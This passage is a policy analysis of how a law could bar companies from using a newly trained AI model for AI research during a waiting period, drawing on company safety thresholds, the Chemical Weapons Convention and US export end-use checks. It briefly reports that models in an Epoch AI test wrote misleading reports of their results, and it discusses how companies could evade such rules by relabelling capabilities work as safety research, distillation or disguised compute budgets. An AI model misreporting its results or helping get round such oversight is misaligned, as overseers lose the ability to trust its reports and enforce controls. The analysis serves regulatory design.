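Amodei's proposed law would forbid using a model "to enhance the capabilities of future frontier AI models". This could mean "in order to enhance" or "with the result of enhancing". The purpose reading is more natural because the ban applies before anyone can see the result. Anthropic's own promise, as quoted by Häggström, removes most of the doubt, since the company commits not to apply a new model to research "aimed at" improving future models.

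The promise covers only "research", so someone could argue that repairing a training run is engineering and therefore permitted. However, the promise applies to all future AI models, whereas the proposed law applies only to frontier ones. Because researchers usually try out ideas on small models first, a company subject to the law might claim that it was only improving a small model and later use the same method on a large one.

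Neither text exempts routine work, so during the waiting period the new model may not filter data or speed up chip code if the aim is to build a better successor. Disputed cases are less disruptive than under a permanent ban, because staff who are unsure about a task can give it to the previous model.

The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would instead require a company to report evidence that a model, "when unprompted", has shown the ability to "materially accelerate or automate" work on advanced AI (the bill names research, development, evaluation, engineering and improvement). The duty would apply only if the company knows or reasonably believes that this could have serious implications for national security or public safety. The bill has been in a House committee since June (LegiScan, 2026).

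This mostly resembles an effect rule with a list of activities attached, but it covers what a model can do and does not limit how the model is used. Read literally, "when unprompted" might exclude an agent that speeds up research because a researcher told it to. Governments also could not use the reports to regulate the company or take enforcement action against it, except to enforce the reporting duty itself or to respond to national security or public safety risks. The reports would therefore be little help in punishing a breach of a waiting period.

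A ban on everything in the bill's list would forbid evaluation, including safety testing. The FRONTIER Act uses a similarly broad list to measure a company's size, counting spending on security and evaluation as AI development spending. That breadth is harmless in a measure of size, but in an end-use restriction it would stop much of the work that the waiting period is meant to leave time for.

### Thresholds in company safety policies

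Several AI companies have published policies with capability thresholds at which they must strengthen their safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) collects the thresholds in force in December 2025, including those on AI research.

| Company | A model reaches the threshold if it | Closest definition |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, lower | can fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher | Activity |
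| Anthropic, higher | can dramatically speed up "effective scaling" (growth in computing power combined with better methods) | Effect |
| OpenAI, lower | helps as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Effect |
| OpenAI, higher | is a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Activity or effect |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Effect |
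| Google DeepMind, automation | can do the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at similar cost | Activity |
| Microsoft | can automate all AI research and development at a fraction of the labour cost, greatly speeding it up | Activity and effect |
| Amazon | can replace human researchers and fully automate work on frontier models that pose severe risks | Activity |

Some of these policies have changed since. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, and Google DeepMind revised its framework in April. OpenAI was rewriting its own in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

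Each threshold describes a model's abilities or results, and none covers the purpose of a particular use. The thresholds could help an agency choose which models to restrict, but they are much less useful for deciding whether a particular request breaks the rule, since a model able to replace a researcher can also answer customers' questions.

OpenAI's higher threshold also shows how late a test of effects can come. The company calls the faster pace a "lagging indicator", and the pace must last several months. If each generation took four weeks, as in OpenAI's example, the company could produce three generations before confirming that it had crossed the threshold. The alternative test, a superhuman research scientist, could give earlier warning, but the forum post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI has set no clear criterion for it. The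 post adds that self-improvement was the only risk category in the GPT-5.5 system card with no outside evaluators.

### The exception for safety research

Most supporters of an end-use restriction want companies to use new models for safety research. Work on society's defences against AI, such as patching a hospital's software, is usually easy to distinguish from AI development because it does not train a better model. Safety research on the models themselves is much harder to distinguish.

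Suppose a researcher asks a new model to devise a training method that penalises misleading reports of results, like those that both models wrote in Epoch AI's test. This is alignment research, which tries to make models behave as their developers intend. A model trained this way would be safer, but it would also be more useful for AI development, because its supervisor could abandon a failed approach sooner if the model admitted the failure.

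Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a major example from the field's history. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, some of whom worked on safety, showed that a model could learn from people's judgements of its behaviour. The technique later became a standard step in turning language models into useful chatbots.

Testing likewise serves both safety and development. A test of whether a model can carry out long tasks unaided helps a company judge how dangerous the model is and see which training recipe produced the more capable model.

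An exception for safety research could be very useful. In one open-ended safety project that IFP describes, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers with similar time. Keeping such a model out of safety research for 90 days could mean losing valuable work. But the project consisted of proposing and testing hypotheses, which is also how researchers improve capabilities, so a company could present capabilities research as safety research. IFP also hopes that solving safety problems would allow automated AI research to continue, in which case even genuine safety work could later speed up AI development.

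A purpose rule needs no separate exception, but it relies on the company to describe its projects honestly. An activity rule could exempt testing, monitoring and the study of finished models while still covering any change to how the company trains a model. Such a rule would be fairly easy to check, but it would forbid work on the honesty method. Larsen and Dean chose an effect test for their cap on computing power. If a waiting period used the same test, the test would exclude much alignment research.

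A better compromise might be to permit the research but delay the use of its results. The company could develop the honesty method with its new model from the first day and test it on isolated copies, but it could not use the method to train a more capable model until the wait ended. A 14-day wait would do little harm. If the wait were 90 days or more, it might keep a safety improvement out of models that the company was training with older tools in the meantime, so an agency would need the power to allow early use of particular results. The rules could also require the company to publish its results, as under the AI Futures Project's limits on computing power, to discourage it from disguising capabilities work as safety research.

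### Permitted work that later reaches AI development

Suppose an engineer has the new model write a faster routine on the third day of the wait, and at first only the customer-facing service uses the routine. On the fifth day, a researcher copies it into the training software. Under a purpose rule, neither person has clearly used the model for AI development, because the engineer intended to help customers and the researcher never used the model at all. The activity rule has a similar gap, because training runs did not use the routine when the model wrote it.

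Copying old code that a model wrote arguably does not "apply that model" to research, so Anthropic's promise may allow it. The broader phrase in Amodei's proposed law might cover it, but a court would have to decide whether using a model's output counts as using the model.

Training data could be a more valuable route. A company may store the new model's answers to customers and then train another model on them, a technique called distillation. Each answer was lawful when produced, but together they could pass some of the new model's abilities directly to the other model. Instructions are another route, since the new model might write a better guide for customer-support agents that the company then gives to older models doing AI research.

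The rule also needs a limit on how indirect a use can be and still count. The company may spend revenue from the new model on chips for training the next one. If that counted as indirect use, the company could not sell the model during the wait, and the restriction would lose its advantages over a ban on the model itself.

One solution is to keep anything the new model produces during the wait out of training software, training data and research experiments until the wait ends. The company would have to label what the model wrote and keep customer code apart from research code. This should be manageable for stored answers and new files, but it would be harder for shared software, where people and older models may rewrite the same routine several times in a month.

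The drafter could add a knowledge test. The AI Incident Reporting Act requires a company to report once it "knows, or reasonably believes" that a reportable event has occurred. An end-use restriction could similarly forbid a use when the person knows or reasonably believes that the output will go into AI development during the wait. The chip engineer in the table would then break the rule, because she knows that training runs use her routine. So would the person who repairs the customer product, unless the rule also required a material benefit to research.

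A hold on output would not cover a researcher who reads the answer to her mathematics question and remembers it. A test of knowledge would cover her, but an inspector would need evidence of what she meant to do with the answer. One such question matters little, but a team determined to cheat could split the design of a training method into hundreds of them, none of which mentioned training.

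## Permitted purposes in the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and now binds 193 countries. Its drafters faced much the same problem as anyone drafting an end-use restriction on AI, because many dangerous chemicals are also useful. Phosgene killed thousands of soldiers in the First World War, and factories now use it to make plastics. The treaty permits this use, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an inspectorate in The Hague, checks that countries are not turning such chemicals into weapons.

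### The purpose test

Article II(1)(a) counts all toxic chemicals and their precursors, the ingredients used to make them, as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The exception applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes".

Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its holder meets both conditions. Suppose a government has 50 tonnes of the nerve agent sarin and insists that it only wants to test gas masks. Nobody can verify what its officials intend, but testing gas masks takes only grams or kilograms, so the stock is illegal whatever their intent.

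Article II(9), the permitted-purposes clause, lists the lawful purposes:

- industry, agriculture, research, medicine and other peaceful work
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons
- military uses that do not depend on a chemical's toxicity, such as rocket fuel
- law enforcement, including riot control

Unlike the Convention, Amodei's waiting period would allow every use of a new model except AI development, so an inspector would have to show that a particular use was forbidden. A permitted-purposes clause for AI would let a company run the new model only for listed purposes, such as serving customers and testing safety, and only in amounts consistent with those purposes. The company would then have to account for all its use of the model.

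### Why the drafters did not rely on a list

The general purpose criterion prohibits chlorine in weapons but allows it for water purification. A treaty that banned a list of substances could not have done both. Listing chlorine would have deprived cities of a common way to purify water, and omitting it would have let armies use it as they did in 1915.

In January 2026, OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian military helicopter had dropped at least one gas cylinder on Kafr Zeita in 2016, injuring 35 people, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). The gas was chlorine, which is not on any of the treaty's lists, but using it to hurt people made it a chemical weapon.

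A list would also have missed poisons that the drafters did not know about. The Soviet Union had developed the Novichok nerve agents in secret, and treaty members listed them only in 2019, a year after someone used one against a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England. The attack was illegal even though the agent was not yet listed. In February 2026, five European governments concluded that epibatidine, a toxin first found in a South American frog, had poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The treaty does not list epibatidine, which chemists had once studied as a possible painkiller. The OPCW's director-general replied that any toxic chemical becomes a chemical weapon when someone uses its toxicity to kill or harm people.

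The wording of the purpose test in Article II(1)(a) already appeared in a negotiating text from the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva forum that drafted the treaty.

### How inspectors check a purpose

The treaty's lists of chemicals, called schedules, determine how closely the OPCW monitors a chemical, not whether it is a weapon. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with little or no peaceful use, such as sarin. Schedule 2 contains chemicals with some commercial uses, such as thiodiglycol, which is used to make both ink and mustard gas. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene. Inspectors may also visit plants that make large amounts of unlisted organic chemicals, because a country might convert such a plant to make weapons.

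Under the treaty's Verification Annex, a country may have no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total at any time, and may acquire no more than one tonne in a year. It may use them only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection. The country may run one small-scale production facility, whose output counts towards the tonne. One other facility may make up to 10 kilograms a year for protective purposes, and approved sites may each make up to 10 kilograms a year for research or medicine. A laboratory that makes less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine does not have to be declared to the OPCW.

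These ceilings are useful because an arsenal is far larger than anything protective research needs. Eight countries have declared more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons in total (OPCW, 2025). An inspector who finds half a tonne of sarin does not have to rely on a difference of a few grams to tell whether it is a research supply or a stockpile.

The treaty applies similar reasoning to unlisted chemicals. A plant can count as a weapons production facility if it makes a chemical that could be used as a weapon but has no lawful use above one tonne a year. The lack of a civilian market is then evidence of the plant's purpose.

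Governments collect figures from their companies and send the OPCW yearly declarations. The UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* gives the timetable. Declarations of past activity are due within 90 days of the end of the year. Plans for Schedule 1 chemicals are due at least 90 days before the year begins, and plans for Schedules 2 and 3 at least 60 days before.

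Inspectors then compare the declarations with what they find. Suppose a factory declares that it makes 50 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year for ink. Inspectors can check how much raw material it bought, how much thiodiglycol it produced and how much it sold. If ten tonnes are missing, the factory has to explain where they went. Inspectors need stronger evidence for that explanation if the building also contains sealed reactors and air filters that an ink factory would not need.

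The table shows the number of sites open to inspection at the end of 2024, the inspections carried out in 2025, and the minimum notice periods given by India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention.

| Type of site | Sites open to inspection | Inspections in 2025 | Minimum notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 24 hours |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 49 | 48 hours |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 120 hours |
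| Other chemical plants | 4,441 | 130 | 120 hours |
| Total | 5,072 | 200 | |

At that pace, inspectors would reach a typical Schedule 1 site every two and a half years but a Schedule 3 site only once in 37 years. The OPCW planned 210 industry inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027. However, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reported that by November 2026 the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid in full, and that its new director-general had told staff operational activities would pause in December.

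Inspectors can also take samples and use instruments to identify the chemicals in them, but they seldom do so at industrial sites. Only six of the 200 industry inspections in 2024 involved sampling. Inspectors mostly rely on documents, interviews and what they can see.

The OPCW recorded no uncertainties in those 200 inspections, but 11 raised issues that needed further attention, and in 108 the inspectors recommended adding information to the declarations. Inspectors made three more visits because of incorrect declarations, and found that the plants were not subject to inspection.

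Trade figures match even less well. When one country ships a Schedule 2 or 3 chemical to another, both are supposed to declare it. Of 807 shipments in 2023 that were large enough to require declaration, 567 showed discrepancies. Many may be innocent, for instance when a shipment leaves in December and arrives in January. The declarations match much better for the far more dangerous Schedule 1 chemicals, which are traded in smaller quantities and receive closer attention: both countries declared 28 of the 29 transfers.

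### Managed access and challenge inspection

The treaty protects chemical companies' trade secrets and governments' military secrets through managed access, which lets a site limit what inspectors see while still demonstrating compliance. The site may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off its computers. It may also limit the analysis of samples to whether listed chemicals or their breakdown products are present, so that inspectors do not learn a recipe. If the site cannot open every room, inspectors may choose some at random. A site that withholds access must make every reasonable effort to address the inspectors' concerns in another way.

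Routine inspections cover only the sites a country has declared. The treaty also allows challenge inspections, in which any member may ask the OPCW to inspect any place in another member's territory, declared or not, and the accused country may not refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council, a group of 41 member countries, can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. Managed access also applies to challenge inspections, and the accused country may wait up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country before letting them into the site.

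No country has ever requested a challenge inspection, as Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*. An accusation strains diplomatic relations and may require the accuser to reveal its intelligence. The accuser would also be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing. In March 2026 the OPCW's director-general called allegations of chemical weapons use in Sudan's civil war a serious concern, but said that his staff had no authority to act on their own initiative. The right to request an inspection may still deter some cheating, but nobody can measure how much. A domestic regulator that could visit an AI company unannounced would have much less reason to hold back.

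Syria shows what can happen when a declaration is false. It joined the treaty in 2013 and declared its weapons. OPCW experts later raised 26 issues with the declaration and had resolved seven by early 2026. In the meantime, Syria amended the declaration 20 times, adding a production facility, four research facilities and six warfare agents it had left out. After the Assad government fell in December 2024, the OPCW estimated that more than 100 locations may have been involved in the programme.

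OPCW experts have recovered some of the evidence because chemical weapons leave physical traces. A sample they took at an undeclared Syrian site in August 2025 contained a chemical warfare agent and its breakdown products. The evidence can still disappear. When a team reached a base near Aleppo in January 2026 to examine 75 cylinders, Syrian officials said the cylinders had been removed a month earlier and had reportedly ended up in a scrapyard. The team found parts there that may have come from the cylinders. Deleting a copy of a model might leave no comparable traces.

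### Protective research

Scientists who design gas masks, detectors and antidotes need real nerve agents to test them. The treaty permits this work but limits its scale and confines it to a few places. The exemption for laboratories that make less than 100 grams does not cover protective research, so a country has to declare any facility that makes sarin for that purpose. The world has only 28 Schedule 1 facilities, in 24 countries. In 2024, inspecting one took about 21 inspector-days on average, compared with eight for an ordinary chemical plant.

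These limits make it hard to hide an arsenal in a defence programme, but they do not reveal the purpose of the scientists' research. A chemist designing a detector for a new poison may first have to make a few grams of it, and those same grams could be the start of a weapons project. Treaty members tolerate this because a few grams are not yet a military threat, and a country that wanted to use the poison in war would still have to build a plant to produce it in quantity.

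The exception for AI safety research has the same ambiguity but lacks the same protection. A company could confine its new model to one isolated group of processors and let only a small safety team use it, which would resemble the treaty's single small-scale facility. But if that team devised a better training method, the company could use it in its next training run, on chips it already owned, without needing a factory.

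### Tear gas and stronger drugs

Police may use tear gas on rioters, but Article I forbids armies to use it as a method of warfare. By the end of 2024, 137 countries had declared holding riot control agents, mainly tear gases. The treaty requires them to declare which chemicals they hold but not how much, so an inspector cannot compare a country's stock with what its police would need.

The purpose of a stock of tear gas may become clear only when someone uses it. In 2024 Ukraine asked the OPCW to examine an incident near the front line. Two laboratories independently found CS, a common tear gas, in the shell of a grenade and in soil from a trench. Police could lawfully have stored CS, but its presence in a trench pointed to use in warfare. The OPCW had no mandate to establish who was responsible.

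Law enforcement is the vaguest of the permitted purposes. In 2002, Russian forces pumped an aerosol of drugs related to fentanyl into a Moscow theatre where gunmen were holding hundreds of hostages. More than 120 hostages died, most of them from the drugs. Unlike tear gas, these drugs act on the central nervous system, and a dose that makes one person unconscious can kill another. The treaty did not make clear whether using them in this way counted as law enforcement.

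In December 2021, treaty members decided by vote, over opposition from Russia and others, that spraying such drugs as an aerosol is inconsistent with law enforcement as a permitted purpose. The decision concerns only aerosols, so doctors may still inject the same drugs as anaesthetics.

In effect, the members kept the purpose test and also prohibited one activity, the same combination that seemed best for an end-use restriction on AI. But they did this 19 years after the siege. Under a 14-day waiting period, a company and its regulator would have only a few days to settle a disagreement about whether repairing a training run counted as AI development.

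### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, also has a purpose test. Countries may keep germs and toxins only in types and amounts justified by peaceful or protective work. But the treaty has no inspectorate. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining, which Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged in 1992. Malcolm Dando and Simon Whitby argue in CBW Magazine (2025) that an effective treaty would need declarations, visits and inspections like those for chemicals, though they think the treaty is unlikely to be strengthened soon.

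Inspectors would have a harder job with biological weapons than with chemical ones, even if the Biological Weapons Convention provided for inspections. A laboratory can grow a large stock of bacteria from a single vial, so a small collection is weak evidence of peaceful intentions. AI models are more like bacteria than like phosgene in this respect, because a single copy can be used to make many more.

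### Type, quantity and equipment for a model

OPCW inspectors infer purpose mainly from what a chemical is, how much of it there is and what equipment surrounds it. Inspecting how a model is used would require equivalents for all three.

The type of chemical matters because some chemicals, such as sarin, have almost no peaceful use. A general-purpose model is more like phosgene or chlorine, which have many, because the same parameters can answer customers, look for security flaws and plan training experiments. Inspectors check these chemicals least. They visit about 3% of sites for Schedule 3 chemicals, such as phosgene, each year, and a plant that makes only chlorine does not have to be declared. A company might build a special version of its model for AI research, trained on its own code and experiments, and a regulator could treat that version like a Schedule 1 chemical, such as sarin.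 However, researchers might do nearly as well by giving the general model a long set of instructions.

Quantity is a poor guide if it means the number of copies, because a company with one copy of a model can make a thousand more for little more than the cost of storage. Scher calls AI systems "trivially copyable" and considers them much harder to detect than human researchers. Stock-taking can reveal the theft of a kilogram of sarin from a laboratory, but it cannot reveal that someone has copied a model to another building, because the original is still there.

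An inspector can compare the thiodiglycol a plant consumes with the ink it produces, but using a model consumes nothing that allows a similar check. Inference takes electricity and processor time, and the same amount of either could have gone into answering a customer's question or a researcher's.

Checking a model's equipment is more promising. A model that can edit training code and launch jobs on the research cluster is equipped for AI development, while one that can only reply to customers is not. An inspector could examine these connections much as she would the pipes in a chemical plant. But a researcher could still ask the customer version a question and copy the answer into AI development work by hand.

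Managed access would be harder to arrange too. A chemical company can log off its computers and still show that it is complying, because inspectors can examine the reactors and test their contents. At an AI company, most of the evidence is on the computers. The prompts and training code that would show a violation are also among its most valuable secrets. Scher suggests that an AI system could screen the code and report only findings about compliance, which would resemble testing a sample only for listed chemicals. The inspectors would then have to know that the system had worked properly and screened the right code.

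The OPCW's timetable would also be too slow for a short waiting period. The declaration covering a January breach might not arrive until March of the following year. Even the 120 hours' notice that an ordinary chemical plant receives would take up more than a third of Anthropic's 14 days.

An AI inspectorate would have a large advantage over the OPCW because it would have far fewer sites to visit. The OPCW spent 2,223 inspector-days on industry in 2024, spread over 200 of more than 5,000 sites. The same effort divided among ten AI companies would put an inspector in each for about 222 days a year, or nearly every working day.

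### Computing time, access rights and budgets

The best reply to these objections is that a regulator could measure computing time instead of copies, as the equivalent of tonnes of a chemical. A copy does nothing until someone runs it, and running a powerful model at scale takes many expensive processors. If inspectors could measure computing time, access rights and project budgets could then help to show what it was used for.

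Suppose a company declares that its new model will use ten million processor-hours during the waiting period, nine million for customers and one million for safety testing. An inspector could compare the nine million with customers' bills and the one million with the testing of earlier models. If those tests had taken only 200,000 hours, the company would have to explain the other 800,000, just as the factory had to explain its missing thiodiglycol. The company would also give the inspector a list of the accounts that could use the model, which would not include those of capabilities researchers. Each job would be recorded under a named project with an approved budget, so the inspector could easily spot a job that had no project.

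This would restore much of the "types and quantities" test. It would work best against the most common kind of use in 2026, in which agents wrote code and monitored runs in bulk. A company that wanted its new model to do that much work in secret would have to hide a lot of computing time or pass it off as something else.

Passing off a prohibited use of a model as a permitted one might not be very difficult. A chemist can test whether a drum labelled as ink ingredients contains them, but a company can give a project any name it chooses. Safety testing is an especially convenient label because nobody knows exactly how much of it a new model needs. A company could also ask for a generous testing budget from the start, so that its later usage would look normal when compared with the budget.

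A ceiling on computing time would also miss small uses that turned out to be important. The chemical treaty can safely overlook 100 grams in a research laboratory because nobody can fight a war with 100 grams. But a few hours with a new model might produce an idea for a better training method, which older models could then test without breaking the rule. That testing could be hard to notice. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the new methods behind two well-known models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing capacity to develop than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide.

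However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and finding out which will survive takes much more computing power. Whether a ceiling would be good enough therefore depends on how the new model speeds up research. If it mainly does a lot of routine work, inspectors who could measure its computing time would have a fair chance of noticing a serious violation. But if it mainly contributes a few ideas that the previous model could not have had, the company could stay well under the ceiling and still get most of the benefit.

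## End-use checks in export control

The United States has long sold powerful computers abroad on condition that the buyers do not use them to design nuclear weapons or missiles. These sales are a closer precedent for AI models than sales of most chemicals, because a powerful computer can do almost any calculation and looks the same whether it is forecasting rain or simulating a warhead.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of goods with both civilian and military uses, and the State Department controls exports of arms. Both carry out end-use checks, in which officials try to confirm who has an exported item and what it is used for.

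### From the licence to the visit

An exporter who needs a licence applies to BIS and names the buyer and the intended use. BIS may refuse, or approve the sale with conditions. *Export Controls* (1999), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes 16 cases in which officials objected to the sale of computers without a licence and later granted one. All 16 licences had the same conditions. The buyer could not pass the computer on without permission and had to follow a written security plan, and the exporter had to verify delivery and installation.

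The buyer may also have to sign an end-use statement, a promise about how the item will be used. Officials can later compare the promise with what they find, provided that the final user signed it. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), one computer company collected statements from its resellers instead of the final users and recorded the end use of several machines as "resale".

Part 744 of the Export Administration Regulations requires a licence even for goods that normally need none if the exporter knows that the buyer will use them for certain purposes, such as making nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Knowledge includes being aware of a high probability of such use, and officials may infer it when an exporter deliberately avoids the facts, for example by not asking about a use it suspects.

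This rule relies on exporters who may know little about their customers. From 1996, American companies could sell moderately powerful computers to civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia without a licence, but had to judge for themselves whether a buyer was civilian. Some officials and company representatives told GAO that the industry lacked the information to judge this, particularly in China. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and received the maximum fine of $8.5 million after 17 computers went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory.

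Congress then required companies to notify the government of each planned sale, and gave officials ten days to object. In just over 13 months, officials objected to 101 of 938 sales.

BIS can also send an officer to the buyer. A pre-licence check, made before shipment, establishes whether the buyer is genuine. A post-shipment verification establishes whether the item arrived and whether the buyer is using it as promised. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) describes the steps. A specialist searches shipping, licensing and intelligence records for risky sales and notifies the foreign government or the company. An officer then visits, collects evidence and recommends one of three ratings:

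- favourable, if the buyer is complying fully
- unfavourable, if there are signs of a violation, such as diversion to another user
- unverified, if the officer could not complete the check, for instance because the buyer would not cooperate

### How often officials check, and what they find

The Bureau of Industry and Security completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, only 54 of them before shipment, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*.

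In fiscal 2024 BIS selected 174 of about 1.8 million exports to China and Hong Kong for an on-site end-use check, or roughly one in 10,000, though that total includes goods of no military interest. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) examined 642 such checks from five years and found 99 still open in the records, a backlog BIS managers learned of only from the auditors. Officers had never carried out 23 of the 99. In 13 other cases, staff had failed to put buyers with unsatisfactory results on a watch list.

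The inspector general's other audit gives results for 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal 2022 and 2023. Officials rated 544 favourable, 38 unfavourable and 94 unverified, so they failed to complete a check more than twice as often as they found signs of a violation.

Blue Lantern, the State Department's end-use check programme for arms exports, closed more than 350 cases in fiscal 2025 and found 27% unfavourable. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reports that the most common reason for an unfavourable finding was refusal to cooperate, in 55 cases. The programme uses a watch list to flag suspicious buyers, so the 27% figure does not apply to arms exports in general.

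Refusing a check has consequences even if nobody can prove a violation. The State Department may deny a licence or remove the buyer from one it has already approved. BIS staff are supposed to put an unverified buyer on a watch list and nominate it for the public Unverified List. A company on the public list can no longer use exceptions that let it receive controlled goods without a licence. In October 2022 BIS also set a timetable for cases where a foreign government blocks a check. After 60 days the buyer could go on the Unverified List, and after another 60 on the stricter Entity List, which can cut a company off from most American technology.

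An AI regulator could adopt the same principle and treat a company's refusal to show its records as a reason to act.

### Where a computer is and what it computes

In November 1997 Congress ordered the Commerce Department to visit every computer above a certain power that American companies sold to about 50 countries of concern. Over the next year companies exported 390 of these computers, and officials verified 104. In China they verified one of 191, mainly because the Chinese government did not allow visits until June 1998, and then only under certain conditions.

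Officers were told to record the computer's serial number, look for upgrades, ask who could use it remotely, and consider whether security seemed too strict for an ordinary business. The department rated all 104 checks favourable, which it defined as meaning that someone had seen the computer and that nothing was inconsistent with the terms of the export.

GAO concluded in 1998 that such visits verify where a computer is, but not how it is used. Officials at the Energy Department's nuclear weapons laboratories said a computer's use was easy to conceal and the visiting officers had no specific training in computers. Experts could establish the use by examining a machine's internal data, but this would be costly and intrusive. GAO made the same point about traditional visits in testimony to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee in May 2000.

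The visits still had some value. One visit, still incomplete in 1999, found that a distributor had apparently sold two computers to a military user, and the Commerce Department opened an investigation. The officers did not need to know what the computers were calculating, because the concern was who had them.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, distinguishes between verifying an item's location, its user and its use. Visits are good at verifying location, sometimes reveal the user and reveal little about use. During an AI company's waiting period, everyone already knows who has the new model, and an inspector could learn which data centres run it. The inspector would still need to establish what the company uses the model for, which is what visits are worst at revealing.

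### Safeguard plans for supercomputers

The United States also tried to control the use of supercomputers directly. In the mid-1980s it agreed with Japan, the only other country that made them, to put a condition on foreign sales. Buyers had to keep nationals of certain communist countries off the machines, according to the State Department's *SIG/TT Executive Committee Meeting* (1985), a declassified set of papers. This limited who could use a supercomputer, which is easier to check than what they use it for.

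The United States sought stronger safeguards when India wanted to buy an American supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. American officials feared that the computer might help to design nuclear weapons or that its technology would reach the Soviet Union. The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations* reported in December 1986 that India had rejected proposals for Americans to operate the computer and make surprise inspections, saying they infringed its sovereignty. Observers widely believed that the United States had given way.

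India and the United States signed an agreement in October 1987, as the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer* reported. India received permission to buy a $20 million Cray, less powerful than the model it had requested. Martin and Raghuram (1996) write in *Fray over Cray* that the computer remained under direct American security at a weather centre in Delhi until 1994, and that the United States blocked its use for space and nuclear research. American supervision therefore seems to have survived in some form, but it is unclear whether anyone regularly read the computer's usage logs.

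Later plans definitely required logs. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)*, a standard text from about 2006, required the buyer to:

- record who used the computer and keep the logs for at least two years
- have security staff inspect programs where necessary and remove any that broke the licence
- approve every user and withdraw passwords from anyone who broke the rules
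- obtain American permission for remote access or upgrades
- admit American officials at short notice to examine programs, logs and users

The standard plan did not require resident American staff, so the buyer's own employees did the daily checking. Most commercial buyers only had to sign a promise about how they would use the computer.

Officials did not always use the powers such plans gave them. In 1998 Commerce Department staff told GAO that they might have reviewed computer logs in the past but no longer did. They had made no short-notice visits and did no remote monitoring, and said the exporter was ultimately responsible for monitoring the plans.

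In at least one case, someone did read the logs. When IBM sold supercomputers to China's national weather service, the American government required a US citizen to check how they were used, according to the trade publication The Next Platform. Zaphiris Christidis, an IBM specialist who was already there adapting weather programs to the machines, did the checks. The logs recorded each program's name and how long it ran. Every three months he sorted the jobs by user and application and wrote a report, which IBM passed to the government. He never found anything suspicious.

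Christidis had all the logs, knew the software, and could compare each job with the work of a weather centre, advantages that an outside inspector might lack. But he worked for a company that wanted to sell China more computers. He joked that nobody would name a file after a nuclear explosion, and a false name might well have fooled him. His reports show that a knowledgeable person can review a large computer's work for years without interrupting it, but not how often that person would catch someone determined to cheat.

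Even complete logs may not show what a calculation is for. In 1994 the United States approved the sale of a Cray supercomputer to a network of Israeli universities, some of which had reportedly done research on nuclear weapons and missiles. The Wisconsin Project, a group that tracks the spread of such weapons, describes the safeguards in *Israel Gets High-Speed Computers*. Cray's staff would always have access to the computer but would not watch it constantly and could not disable it. The universities could lawfully use it to design aircraft, and an expert would have found the airflow calculations for an aircraft nearly impossible to distinguish from those for a missile. AI safety research can be just as hard to distinguish from capabilities research.

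The Energy Department eventually supported selling Israel the large shared computer but opposed selling smaller ones to individual universities. It reasoned that scientists who wanted to work on bombs would be less likely to be caught on a small machine of their own. If this is right, confining a new AI model to a small safety team would reduce the number of people who could misuse it, but also the number of colleagues who would notice misuse.

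Safeguards can also lapse as technology improves. In 1991 the White House defined a supercomputer as a computer capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second (Fitzwater, *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on Supercomputer Export Controls*, 1991). A few years later the limit was 7,000 million, about 36 times as high. The Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site* describes a computer that officials first voted against selling because Americans could not visit the site. Once the limit rose, the computer no longer needed a security plan, and the sale could go ahead. A waiting period for unusually capable models would also need a threshold that rose as the technology improved, and each change would give companies a chance to press for an exemption.

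### Chips for training AI

BIS now applies the knowledge rule to AI training. In a May 2025 policy statement, it warned that a company may need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the data centre will train AI models for a business headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo, and that the models will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning also covers Americans who knowingly help with such training.

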